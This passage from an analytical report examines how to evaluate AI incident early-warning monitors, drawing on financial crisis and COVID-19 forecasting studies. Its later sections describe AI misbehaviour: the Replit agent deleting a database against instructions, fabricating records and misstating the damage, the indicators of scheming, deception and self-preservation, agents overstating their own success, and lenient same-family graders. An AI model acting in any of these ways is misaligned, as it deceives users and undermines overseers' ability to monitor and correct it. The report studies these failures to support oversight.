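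Alessi and Detken's formula weighs error rates, so the price of a single miss depends on how rare the event is. With ten escalations in 500 months and θ = 0.5, one miss counts as much as 49 false alarms. Sarlin, in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, corrected for this by weighing individual errors. With P for the share of periods followed by an event and μ for the weight of a miss, the formulas are:

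loss = (μ × number of misses + (1 − μ) × number of false alarms) / number of periods

relative usefulness = 1 − loss / min(μP, (1 − μ)(1 − P))

A perfect system has a relative usefulness of 100%, and one that does worse than the better simple policy has a negative value.

The cost–loss example supplies a value for μ. A false alarm wastes 20, and a miss costs 380 more than acting would have. The weights are therefore 19 to 1, and μ is 0.95. Applied to the three thresholds of the hypothetical monitor with ten escalations in 500 months, the measures disagree completely:

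| Threshold | Escalations caught | False alarms | Noise-to-signal ratio | Alessi and Detken, θ = 0.5 | Sarlin, μ = 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 4 | 8 | **0.04** | 0.19 | 36% |
| Middle | 7 | 33 | 0.10 | 0.32 | **53%** |
| Loose | 9 | 111 | 0.25 | **0.34** | 32% |

If a miss and a false alarm counted equally (μ = 0.5), all three thresholds would have negative usefulness on Sarlin's measure, and the best policy would be to ignore the monitor. *Bank Networks from Text* (2014) likewise notes that with an imperfect crisis model, never signaling can easily be the better choice unless misses weigh much more than false alarms.

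The weights are a policy choice and can't be determined from data. Alessi and Detken thought central bankers usually minded false alarms more than misses, partly because the public would blame them for ending a boom over a false alarm. An AI company whose product is popular faces similar pressure.

#### Setting the threshold before seeing the results

Most of this work picks the threshold that scored best on past data. Sarlin and von Schweinitz showed that this can make a model with no skill appear useful. With purely random data, the optimised threshold had an apparent usefulness of 0.03 for 100 observations and 0.0018 for 10,000. They proved that for calibrated probabilities the best long-run threshold is 1 − μ, regardless of the data. In the cost–loss example, that threshold is 0.05, the same as C / L.

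They then tested the fixed threshold on the crisis model for 28 countries. For policymakers who gave misses a weight of at least 0.7, it raised relative usefulness on data from 2005 to 2007 by 3 percentage points on average. Building the weights into the fitting of the model raised it by 10 points. These gains are modest, and in their simulations the differences were mostly not statistically significant. The stronger argument for the fixed threshold is its stability. At μ = 0.8 it stayed at 20%, while the optimised threshold moved between about 13% and 28% as new data came in, so a country could have gone from safe to alarming without any change in its economy.

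A fixed threshold, however, depends on calibration. If the stated probabilities are all twice the true ones, it will raise too many alarms. Optimising the threshold will partly correct for this.

### Triggers for international escalation

Proposals for AI rarely specify a probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that the nuclear and aviation industries use precise probabilistic thresholds but warns against the analogy with AI. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) proposes that governments define "red lines" for unacceptable risks and use incident monitoring to refine and enforce them.

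The most detailed proposal is by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. It sorts incidents into three outcomes: "escalate" for those that need international coordination, "alert" for those worth sharing information about, and "discard". An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. whether AI was a causal factor
2. whether the incident is in scope
3. whether it belongs to a short list that warrants immediate escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or loss of control by the developer
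4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case the assessor judges them together
5. what kind of harm occurred and whether it reached level 4 on a five-level severity scale
6. whether containing it requires several countries
7. whether it did irreversible damage that affects other countries
8. whether it was a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere

The third criterion copies the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of diseases such as smallpox. Existing AI laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues read California's SB 53 as treating stolen model weights as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. They also cite the law's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a breach affecting 10,000 people could easily fall below these.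 They prefer the graduated thresholds in the EU's rules for financial firms, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) recommend defining measurable proxies in advance for legal terms that nobody can apply under time pressure.

#### The test on past incidents

According to Gomez and colleagues, nobody had previously tested such criteria on real AI incidents. They checked what the framework would have recommended in ten cases, given the evidence available at different times. The result was escalate for five cases, alert for two and discard for three.

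The exercise shows that people can apply the criteria, and it exposed gaps. It does not give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, because the researchers chose the cases to cover different risks and no independent panel decided which ones deserved escalation. Two of the five escalated cases also draw on the same entry in the AI Incident Database.

The severity gate, which requires level 4, is a particular problem. Sexual deepfakes made with Grok and psychological harm from chatbots both passed it, yet the paper reports that neither reached level 4 in any single category when the researchers used the scale's quantified descriptions. The decision to escalate them therefore rested on judgement, and another team might have decided differently.

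A better test would add a random sample of ordinary incidents from the database to measure how often minor incidents meet the criteria for escalation. Assessors outside the team would apply the criteria using only the evidence available at the time, and a separate panel would decide which cases had needed an international response.

Gomez and colleagues recognise that no single-event trigger suits continuing harms, such as chatbots' effects on mental health, because a trigger based on the presence of harm would always be on. They suggest using the method banks use for fraud, which is to track losses against a normal level and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. They concede that too few AI incidents have been recorded to establish normal levels. If a harm averages four reports a month, chance alone will produce eight or more in about one month in 20, so a trigger set at double the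 normal level would give a false alarm every year or two. If the average is 40 reports a month, a doubling by chance is extremely unlikely. Developers have enough usage data for such a trigger, but most outsiders' incident counts are too small.

### When events are too few to calibrate

*Toward robust early-warning models* (Holopainen and Sarlin, 2015) draws on only 15 financial crises, in 15 European countries between 1976 and 2014. A monitor for severe AI incidents may have even fewer relevant events, perhaps one or two or none, but it can still make weaker claims that an evaluator can test.

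#### Ordered categories

A monitor can rank risks without claiming to know the probabilities. The three thresholds of the hypothetical monitor divide its 500 months into four categories:

| Category | Months | Escalations | Observed frequency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Very high | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| High | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| Moderate | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Low | 380 | 1 | 0.3% |

These data clearly support the claim that months rated high or very high are more dangerous than months rated low. They don't support assigning a probability of 33% to the top category, because four in 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 10% to 65%. The order of the top two categories is also uncertain, because a split at least this favourable to the monitor would occur about one time in ten if they were equally risky. The record may justify only two categories, and the operator has to define them before the results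 come in.

#### Expert probabilities on small questions

Experts can give probabilities for events that have never happened, but one severe event is not enough to test how accurate those probabilities are. An operator could test the experts on many smaller questions, asking them every month whether the AI Incident Database will add a case of an agent breaking into an outside organisation, or whether a named developer will withdraw a model. Three hundred such questions, including 60 where the event happened, would give a usable reliability table and a Brier score to compare with the score from always forecasting the base rate. The questions should concern separate developments, so that the answers are independent.

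A good record on these questions shows that the experts handle probabilities around 20% well, but it is little evidence that their forecast of 0.5% for a catastrophe is accurate. If the true rate were 0.5%, 600 such forecasts would produce three events on average, and anything from none to six would be unremarkable. A true rate of 1% would produce six on average, so even 600 questions could not reliably distinguish the two rates.

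#### Abstaining

A monitor can also report that the evidence is insufficient, as Mengesha and colleagues do with their Unclassifiable label. Gomez and colleagues' framework has no such outcome. They discarded an alleged ricin poisoning plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Labeling the case "unresolved" would have been more accurate and kept it open for new evidence.

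The operator should decide in advance when the monitor will abstain. Holopainen and Sarlin noted that earlier work had not tested whether a crisis probability might exceed its threshold through sampling error alone, so they repeatedly resampled the data to estimate an uncertainty range around each probability. With their method, a monitor could abstain whenever that range includes the threshold. The evaluator should report the share of cases in which the monitor did not abstain alongside its score, because a monitor that abstains on every hard case will look very accurate.

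A responder still has to decide what to do when the monitor abstains. In the cost–loss example, suppose the probability of harm is equally likely to be 2% or 14%. That range includes the 5% threshold, so the monitor abstains. The average probability is 8%, at which waiting would cost 32 on average and acting would cost 20, so the developer should act. If the developer could first find out which probability was right, it would act only at 14%, and its average cost would fall from 20 to 14. An investigation that found this out in time would therefore be worth up to 6.

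## Testing what each data source adds

An operator who doubts an alarm will usually look for another source that confirms it. The extra source helps only if it can be right when the source that raised the alarm is wrong.

### How much a confirming signal is worth

The likelihood ratio measures the weight of a signal by comparing how often it appears before an event with how often it appears otherwise:

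likelihood ratio = sensitivity / false-alarm rate

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a monitor tracks voice-cloning fraud, and 2% of months come just before an escalation. News coverage jumps in half of those months and in 10% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 5. Complaints to a regulator jump at the same rates. The odds of an escalation start at 1 to 49, and a jump in news coverage raises them to 5 to 49, a probability of 9%. If complaints jump too and the two signals err independently, the odds rise to 25 to 49, or 34%. But if people complain only because they read the news coverage, complaints jump whenever coverage does, and the probability stays at 9%.

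Over 1,000 months, the numbers look like this:

| | Months before an escalation | Other months | Probability of an escalation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All months | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| News coverage jumps | 10 | 98 | 9% |
| Both jump, with independent errors | 5 | about 10 | 34% |
| Both jump, but complaints only follow the news | 10 | 98 | 9% |

Most real pairs of sources fall in between. To find out where, the evaluator measures the ratio for complaints using only the months in which news coverage had already jumped. If that ratio is 2, the combined odds are 10 to 49, a probability of 17%.

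The benefit of combining news coverage and complaints in a simple alarm rule also depends on whether their errors are independent. If they are, an alarm triggered by either signal catches 75% of escalations with a false-alarm rate of 19%, while one that requires both catches 25% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If complaints only follow the news, both rules catch 50% with a false-alarm rate of 10%, the same as news coverage alone.

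### Six digital signs of COVID-19

Epidemiologists tested such combinations during the COVID-19 pandemic. Kogan, Clemente and colleagues (2021), in *An early warning approach to monitor COVID-19 activity with multiple digital traces*, followed six data streams in American states and measured how far ahead of confirmed cases and deaths each one moved. They fitted an exponential curve to the last 14 days of each stream and calculated p, the probability that the stream was not growing. They recorded a signal when p fell below 5%.

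| Data stream | Lead in the first wave, March to May 2020 |
|---|---|
| Posts on Twitter (now X) | 2–3 weeks before cases and 3–4 weeks before deaths; first to rise in 35 states |
| Google searches | 2–3 weeks before cases and 3–4 weeks before deaths; first to rise in 7 states |
| Smart thermometers | About 3 weeks before deaths |
| GLEAM, a computer model of the epidemic | 15 days before cases |
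| Clinicians' searches in UpToDate, a medical reference database | Before cases, but last to rise in 37 states |
| Movement of mobile phones | 3–4 weeks before falls in cases and deaths; not used to predict rises |
| Combined alarm | 19.5 days before cases and 29 days before deaths |

The lead times over deaths are less impressive than they look. People who died of COVID-19 usually developed symptoms about 20 days earlier, so even a thermometer that detects fever when it starts would be nearly three weeks ahead of deaths.

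Some lead times also changed between versions of the study. In a preprint with the same title, Kogan, Clemente and colleagues (2020) found that movement fell five to six weeks before cases and deaths did, and that GLEAM was 22 days ahead of deaths. The journal version gives three to four weeks for movement and five days for GLEAM.

#### Combining the streams

To get a single alarm, Kogan and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the streams' p-values:

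combined p = n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ)

Kogan and colleagues chose the harmonic mean of the p-values because it does not require the streams to be independent. Fisher's method, the usual alternative, multiplies the p-values and assumes independence. If one stream has a p-value of 8% and another copies it, Fisher's method gives a combined value of about 4% and raises an alarm, while the harmonic mean stays at 8%. Kogan and colleagues note that Fisher's method would catch more outbreaks but also raise more false alarms.

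The harmonic mean also has a weakness, which is that one strong signal can trigger the combined alarm. With five streams, a single p-value below 1% brings the combined figure below 5%, whatever the other four are. A burst of news that set off a wave of Twitter posts could therefore trigger the alarm without any rise in infections.

Kogan and colleagues then counted how many rises in cases, deaths and flu-like illness had a signal in the 30 days before. The combined alarm caught about 75%, while no single stream except UpToDate caught more than 60%. This is good evidence that the combined alarm beat most of its streams, but it doesn't show which streams the alarm needed. To find that out, the researchers would have to rerun the test leaving out one stream at a time.

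#### The second period

The first wave was also a weak test, because cases rose across much of the country within a few weeks. Any data stream that rose nationally in early March would have seemed to give early warning in many states at once, so the 50 states provide far fewer than 50 independent tests.

Data from June to September 2020 provided a harder test, and the ranking changed. Clinicians' searches on UpToDate had been the last data source to rise in most states during the first wave, but over the summer they had the longest typical lead over cases. GLEAM's lead shrank from 15 days to one. An operator who had dropped UpToDate in May for being slow would have lost the earliest sign of rising cases that summer.

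Kogan and colleagues also built a forecast of when cases would start to rise, trained it on the first period and tested it on the second. It predicted half of the rises two weeks ahead and three-quarters one week ahead. Unlike the combined alarm, this forecast treats each stream as independent evidence. But news coverage affects both Google searches and Twitter posts, so the forecast can count one big story twice.

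### Outbreak alarms in 97 counties

Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues (2023) studied many more outbreaks in *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems*. Their data covered 97 American counties from January 2020 to January 2022. They defined an outbreak as beginning when the probability that each infected person was infecting more than one other on average stayed above 95% for at least two weeks. They found 464 outbreaks and used the first in each county only for training, which left 367 for testing.

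The study compared three kinds of alarm. The naive rule raised an alarm whenever a county's weekly cases went up. The single-source method used one search term, and the multiple-source method combined up to six data streams. An alarm counted as early if it came no more than six weeks before the outbreak.

| | Naive rule | Best single source ("How long does covid last?") | Multiple sources |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
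| Early warning | 337 (92%) | 237 (65%) | 254 (69%) |
| Alarm as the outbreak began | 23 | 25 | 30 |
| Alarm up to two weeks late | 1 | 30 | 26 |
| No alarm | 6 | 75 | 57 |
| False alarms, no rise in cases | 617 | 374 | 110 |
| False alarms, some rise in cases but no outbreak | 252 | 139 | 36 |
| Early warnings as a share of early warnings and false alarms | 28% | 32% | 64% |

The naive rule had the highest hit rate, with early warnings for 337 of the 367 outbreaks, but it also raised 869 false alarms. A high hit rate was almost guaranteed, because if weekly cases were as likely to rise as to fall, they would rise at least once in six weeks 98% of the time.

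The multiple-source method's main advantage over the best search term is that it raised far fewer false alarms. It gave only 17 more early warnings, but it raised 146 false alarms instead of 513. For whole states, it gave slightly fewer early warnings (119 against 128, out of 202 outbreaks) but raised 24 false alarms without a rise in cases, compared with 171 for the search term.

Stolerman and colleagues describe the method's record a little more favourably. Of the 57 outbreaks without an alarm, they count only 10 as missed. They call the other 47 "soft warnings" because the score had reached at least 70% of the alarm threshold. An official who acts only on alarms would have missed all 57. Stolerman and colleagues also put the share of false alarms at 28%, a figure that leaves out the 36 alarms that preceded a mild rise in cases.

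#### Six votes from similar searches

The extra sources may not explain all of the improvement, because the two methods also use different rules for raising an alarm. The multiple-source method picks the six data streams with the best record in each county and counts how many of them began to grow in the past three weeks. It raises an alarm when that count reaches a set minimum.

Those votes were often near-duplicates. For the second outbreak in each county, the method chose searches for "covid" in 95 of the 97 counties, "covid-19" in 89 and "covid symptoms" in 74. One news story could easily raise all three. In each round of county outbreaks, the ten streams it chose most often were all Google searches except for confirmed cases. Twitter posts, clinicians' searches and phone movement were never among them. A system that nominally uses several data suppliers may therefore depend almost entirely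 on one.

#### How much of the test was prospective

Each forecast used a model trained only on earlier outbreaks in the same county, and the researchers delayed each data series to imitate reporting lags. This is a much better test than fitting and scoring a model on the same outbreaks. But fixed delays only approximate the data available at the time of each forecast, and the method's design appears to have changed after the outcomes were known.

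In March 2022, Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues (2022) posted a preprint under the same title that covered the same 367 outbreaks. The results for the naive rule and the single searches are identical in both versions. Those for the multiple-source method are not:

| Multiple-source method | Preprint, March 2022 | Journal, January 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early warnings, of 367 outbreaks | 213 | 254 |
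| False alarms, no rise in cases | 114 | 110 |
| Early warnings in the Omicron wave, of 62 outbreaks | 42 (68%) | 54 (87%) |

One visible change is that the journal version restricts the symptom searches to those related to COVID-19. The preprint's method could choose from a wide range of health searches and sometimes picked "acne" or "abdominal obesity". The correction is sensible and may well improve future alarms. However, the method was revised when all 62 Omicron outbreaks were already on record, so the 87% is not a prospective result. A fair test of the revised method would use outbreaks that began after January 2023.

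Omicron also struck many counties almost simultaneously, so its 62 outbreaks provide less evidence than 62 unrelated ones would.

### Removing one source at a time

A source-removal test answers the question that both studies leave open. The evaluator can run it in five steps:

1. Run the full monitor on as-of data and record its hits, false alarms and lead times.
2. Remove one source, refit the monitor and reset its threshold so that it raises the same number of alarms as before. Repeat for every source.
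3. Remove sources that share an origin together, as a group.
4. Repeat the whole test on a later period.
5. Compare what each source adds with what it costs.

Here is an invented result for a monitor that may raise 200 alarms in a period with 60 escalations:

| Version of the monitor | Escalations caught |
|---|---:|
| All four sources | 42 |
| Without news | 41 |
| Without the AI Incident Database | 41 |
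| Without both news and the AI Incident Database | 29 |
| Without posts on X | 38 |
| Without court filings | 34 |

News and the AI Incident Database (AIID) each seem almost worthless when removed alone, because each can replace the other. When both are removed, the monitor loses 13 catches. An operator who tested sources one at a time and then dropped all those that seemed unnecessary would discard the most valuable information in the system.

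Differences of a few catches can easily be luck. Suppose no reduced version caught an escalation that the full monitor had missed. If posts on X made no difference, all four changes would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. For the eight catches lost without court filings, the probability is one in 128. An evaluator needs at least six changes in one direction, and none in the other, to get below the conventional 5% threshold. A monitor with only ten escalations on record will almost never meet that standard, so it is better to run the test on a more common event.

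#### When a source disappears

Refitting the monitor without a source shows how well it would work once its operator had adapted to the loss. The evaluator should also cut the source off without refitting, to see what happens when it first fails. A broken feed may send zeros, which a badly designed monitor will show as a sudden improvement in safety. The monitor should therefore show "no data" separately from "no incidents".

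Such losses are common. UpToDate stopped providing its data to Stolerman and colleagues after March 2021, nine months before the Omicron wave, and by April 2022 Apple was no longer updating its page of movement data. The Loss of Control Observatory, an AI monitor, relies on searching X. Its operators could rerun past months with half the posts missing, or with posts arriving a week late, to see how its trend would change if X restricted access.

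#### What a source costs

If access to X costs $40,000 over the test period and adds four catches, each extra catch costs $10,000. If court filings cost $16,000 and add eight catches, each extra catch costs $2,000. The evaluator should include the cost of the staff time needed to read the material and maintain the connection, which can exceed the subscription price. Collecting personal data, such as private conversations, also intrudes on the privacy of the people who wrote it, so an operator should have to show a clear gain first.

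### Tracing AI evidence to its origin

The best-known AI monitors each rely mainly on one kind of evidence, so anyone who wants several sources has to combine monitors. Many of them pass on the same material:

| Source | Where its evidence usually begins | What it may repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The OECD's AIM | News articles | Company disclosures, viral posts, other monitors' reports |
| AIID | Mostly news articles, some official statements | Largely the same material as AIM |
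| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X | News that users are discussing |
| Developers' disclosures | Their own logs | Little, but the press and databases then repeat them |
| California's collision reports | Manufacturers' legal filings | Little; the press covers only some of the same collisions |
| Victim surveys | Interviews | Little, although news may affect what people remember |

One event can appear in several sources in this network, and a reader could mistake each appearance for separate confirmation. The press reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a database in July 2025, and AIID listed the deletion as incident 1152. Two of the Loss of Control Observatory's incidents apparently describe the same deletion. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology used the AIID entry as the first example in a paper on losing control of AI.

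One monitor can also record another's output as new data, as when AIM filed the news of the Observatory's July 2026 figures as an incident. In an early-warning system that used both monitors, the Observatory's count would have raised the alarm score twice.

The evaluator records the earliest traceable document behind each item, such as a post, a court filing or a log entry, and counts items with the same origin once. A later account deserves extra weight only if its author checked something that could have contradicted the original, so a newspaper's rewrite of a company blog post gets none. Information Age's account of the Medicare breach drew on parliamentary documents, so it could have exposed errors in OpenAI's version.

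Even within a single source, one viral story can produce many of the posts that the Observatory collects. Redrawing the Observatory's chart without each story in turn would show whether a jump depends on just one of them.

When the origins of the data are hard to trace, false alarms can help show whether two sources share errors. If AIM gives a false signal in 10% of quiet months overall, but in 60% of the quiet months when AIID also gives one, the two clearly share errors. Combining their signals would then overstate the confidence in an alarm, for the same reason that this overlap makes a capture–recapture estimate too low.

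### Seven proposed signs of losing control

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a way to combine signals about a much more severe event, loss of control. This is defined as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has gone outside its authorised limits and its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. The proposal borrows a method that American intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to watch for military attacks. Analysts list in advance the behaviours that might precede the event (indicators) and then look for evidence that these behaviours are occurring (indications).

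| Indicator | What it means | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply | Missing or inconsistent reasoning records |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with how susceptible the target is |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | Different answers in tests and in real use |
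| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Hidden errors, resistance to being switched off |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking access, tools or data beyond set limits | Unusual network connections or permission requests |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal learned wrongly in training | Success in training but harmful results in new settings |
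| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually ceasing to behave as intended | Unlogged changes to the model |

The list came from four closed-door discussions with experts between April and October 2025, along with interviews and two crisis simulations. This is a reasonable way to decide what to watch, but it does not show that any of the behaviours predicts loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. Without a single loss-of-control event, nobody can calculate a sensitivity or likelihood ratio for any of the seven indicators, so their predictive value has not been demonstrated.

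The paper reports that all seven behaviours have appeared in experiments, academic research and products in use. But if almost every advanced model shows some deception under testing, deception has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so a warning system can't use it to distinguish the models that will later escape control from those that won't.

#### One incident, several indicators

The paper sorts the evidence into warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in products. The conditions listed for level 4 are widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The summary of the levels does not specify whether all four must hold.

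The Replit case shows how assessors could rate the same incident differently. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the agent deleted the database despite instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that the data could not be restored. They associate this behavior with deception, self-preservation and scheming. One assessor could call it an isolated incident and choose Level 2, while another could choose Level 4 by pointing to these three indicators as well as the concealment and harm.

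Treating the three indicators as converging evidence would also be double counting, because all three labels interpret the same few actions by one agent. If each label had a likelihood ratio of 5, multiplying the three ratios would raise a 2% prior to 72%. Counting the labels as one signal would raise it to 9%.

#### Testing the indicators on a more common event

The indicators could still help predict less extreme events, such as an agent breaking into an outside organisation's systems. To check this, evaluators would use fixed tests to rate each new model on all seven indicators before release, then record which models were involved in a break-in over the next six months.

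Suppose 10 of 40 models were, and the ratings for two of the indicators turned out like this:

| Rated high before release | Models with a later break-in (10) | Other models (30) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deception | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Although deception would have preceded nine of the ten cases, it would have been useless as a warning. Resource acquisition would have missed four of the ten but would have been informative. It is also the easiest of the seven indicators to measure, because network connections and permission requests leave a record that needs little interpretation. The evaluator could then remove one indicator at a time, as with any other data source. They would have to account for how widely each model was used and for similar faults in models from the same developer.

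## When the monitored AI helps produce the data

Removing a data source shows how much a monitor depends on it, but not whether the source's contents are reliable. In AI monitoring, the monitored system may have written those contents, a model from the same company may have labelled them, and the company may have chosen which to publish. As a result, the number of recorded incidents can fall without any reduction in harm.

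### Google Flu Trends

The clearest precedent is Google Flu Trends, which used search queries to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor about flu-like illness. Google built it to predict the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which usually came out two weeks later. In February 2013, the journal Nature reported that Flu Trends' estimates were more than double the CDC's.

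*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a study of the following season, builds on an article the same researchers published in Science in March 2014. The Science article showed that the problem began well before it made headlines. Google Flu Trends' estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and they were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. If the errors had been random, about half the estimates would have been too high.

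One explanation for the overestimates from Google's flu model is that alarming news made healthy people search for flu. That may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but it can't account for two years of overestimates, and the model hadn't overestimated flu during earlier scares.

Another explanation is overfitting. The engineers compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points to find the best matches. Some terms matched just because they were popular in winter, and the engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball. The original model then missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season, and the engineers revised it that year. Overfitting explains why a model does badly on new data, but it doesn't in itself explain why errors would nearly always run in one direction.

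The researchers put more weight on changes to Google's search service. Google reported 86 changes in June and July 2012. It had announced in June 2011 that results would suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that they would list possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. Someone with a cough who follows these suggestions makes extra flu searches, so each illness produces more queries than it did when the engineers fitted the model. In line with this, searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold closely tracked the model's errors.

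The June 2011 change came shortly before the run of overestimates, but the February 2012 change came six months into it and so can't have started it. Google never published the 45 search terms in its model, so outsiders could not rerun it with and without the changes. The researchers therefore claim only that the changes were probably part of the cause.

A correction did not have to wait for the cause. The article compared the average error of three methods over a period that none of them had used for fitting:

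| Method | Average error |
|---|---:|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Projection from older CDC reports | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

The projection alone beat Google's model, but adding the search data cut the projection's error by a quarter, so the searches did hold useful information. The combination worked because Google's errors persisted from week to week, and each new CDC report made it possible to measure the latest error. Most AI incident monitors have no comparable reports that could be used to correct them.

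### Four routes for error

An AI system or its developer can distort the data in four main ways:

| Route | Likely direction of the error | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The AI writes or shapes the records | Too low if its accounts omit failures, too high if it prompts extra reports | Its accounts conflict with file histories, network logs or other traces |
| The AI, or a close relative, labels the records | Too low if the grader overlooks its relatives' failures | People or unrelated models find failures that the grader missed |
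| The developer controls logging, disclosure and the product | Either way | The count jumps when a policy or product changes |
| The system behaves differently when observed | Usually too low | Failure rates rise when tests become harder to recognise |

Several routes can operate at once. In the flu case, Google's product influenced what people searched for, and Google also decided when to change the product and what to reveal about the model.

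### When the AI writes the records

Coding agents' descriptions of their own work often become the record of what happened. The Replit agent that deleted a database in July 2025 wrongly claimed that the data could not be restored. A monitor that relied on the agent's messages would have overstated the damage by recording the loss as permanent. Understating the damage is probably more common, because when an agent says a failed task is finished, its user has no reason to report a problem.

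An evaluator can estimate the error by taking a random sample of tasks and comparing the agent's account of each with evidence from other software, such as file histories and payment records. If agents reported success on 95% of the tasks but the other evidence confirmed success on only 90%, the agents' accounts would omit half of the failures. This check works for deleted files and unauthorised payments but not for bad advice, which may leave no trace outside the conversation.

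A chatbot can also change how many people complain. Suppose a developer adds a reporting link that the chatbot offers whenever a user seems upset. Reports may double within a week even though the chatbot gives the same answers as before, just as Google's suggestions could increase flu searches even if no more people had flu. A chatbot that reassures dissatisfied users could similarly reduce reports without fixing the problems behind them.

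### When a related model grades the records

A grader that gets worse can make a small improvement look like a large one. In this invented example, the grader raises no false flags, and each period has 100,000 conversations:

| | First period | Second period | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True failures | 5,000 (5%) | 4,000 (4%) | −20% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 90% | 60% | |
| Failures found | 4,500 (4.5%) | 2,400 (2.4%) | −47% |
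| Failures missed | 500 | 1,600 | +220% |

The developer could report in good faith that failures had almost halved. Checking the flagged conversations would not expose the mistake, because the additional failures the grader missed are all in conversations it passed.

Sensitivity might drop because the developer replaced the grader or because the product's remaining failures are subtler. It might also drop because the new grader comes from the same model family as the product and grades that family's output leniently.

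#### Whether models favour their own family

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Judges from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, 9,312 judgements in all, and no judge rated its own answers. "Support" in the next table is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, with ties counted as half:

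| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The average difference is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. It comes from comparing different judges on the same family's answers, so that differences in answer quality aren't mistaken for bias. Measuring how much each judge prefers its own family's answers to other families' answers would mix the two. By that measure, Qwen seems biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, but Qwen's answers were the strongest in the test and Yi's the weakest.

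Quality could still play a part if each judge detected real merits in its relatives' answers that the other judges missed. Awuni and colleagues controlled for human labels to check this, and the effect was just as strong. But the two human labellers agreed only moderately, so the check can't rule out small differences in quality.

Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. Judges found this text easier to predict, and when the researchers adjusted for that, the family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference. If it does, a judge trained on similar text could be lenient too, even if another company made it.

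Results for newer models are mixed. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges and found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. When rating written descriptions, the GPT judge scored GPT's lower than the Gemini judge did (0.48 against 0.58). The Gemini judge scored Gemini's descriptions 7 points higher than the GPT judge did, but it also scored Claude's 9 points higher. On a second measure, task accuracy, each judge scored its own family 5 or 6 points higher than the other judge did, while both gave Claude the same score. That resembles the pattern in the older models.

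*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found small differences, in both directions, between the scores judges gave their own model family and the scores other judges gave it. A Qwen judge, for example, was nearly 3 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

Models are therefore lenient towards related models in some settings, usually by a few points, and an operator can't assume that this leniency is present or absent. None of these studies had models label incidents, and a preference between two answers does not translate directly into lost sensitivity. A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 60% would be surprisingly large for leniency alone, and a changed grader or subtler failures would be more likely causes.

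The risk also depends on what text the model grades. The OECD's monitor uses OpenAI's models to sort stories about OpenAI's products, but journalists wrote most of those stories, so familiar wording should matter little. The risk is greater when a developer's model grades its own chatbot's conversations, because the model is grading text like its own. The Loss of Control Observatory, which scores posts with a Claude model, could test for this bias by having models from three developers score the same posts about each developer's agents. If Claude gave lower scores than the other two models to posts about Claude, but not to posts about other agents, its scores would understate Claude's share of the incidents.

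### When the developer controls the record

Companies also influence the data without any model being involved. OpenAI's publication of one statistic accounted for much of the jump in recorded self-harm cases in the AI Incident Database. A company that keeps logs for a shorter time will find fewer old incidents, and one that starts to search its logs will find more, but neither change affects how much harm its products do. A product change that prevents real harm should lower the count too.

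For some subjects, outsiders have almost no evidence except what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary company releases.

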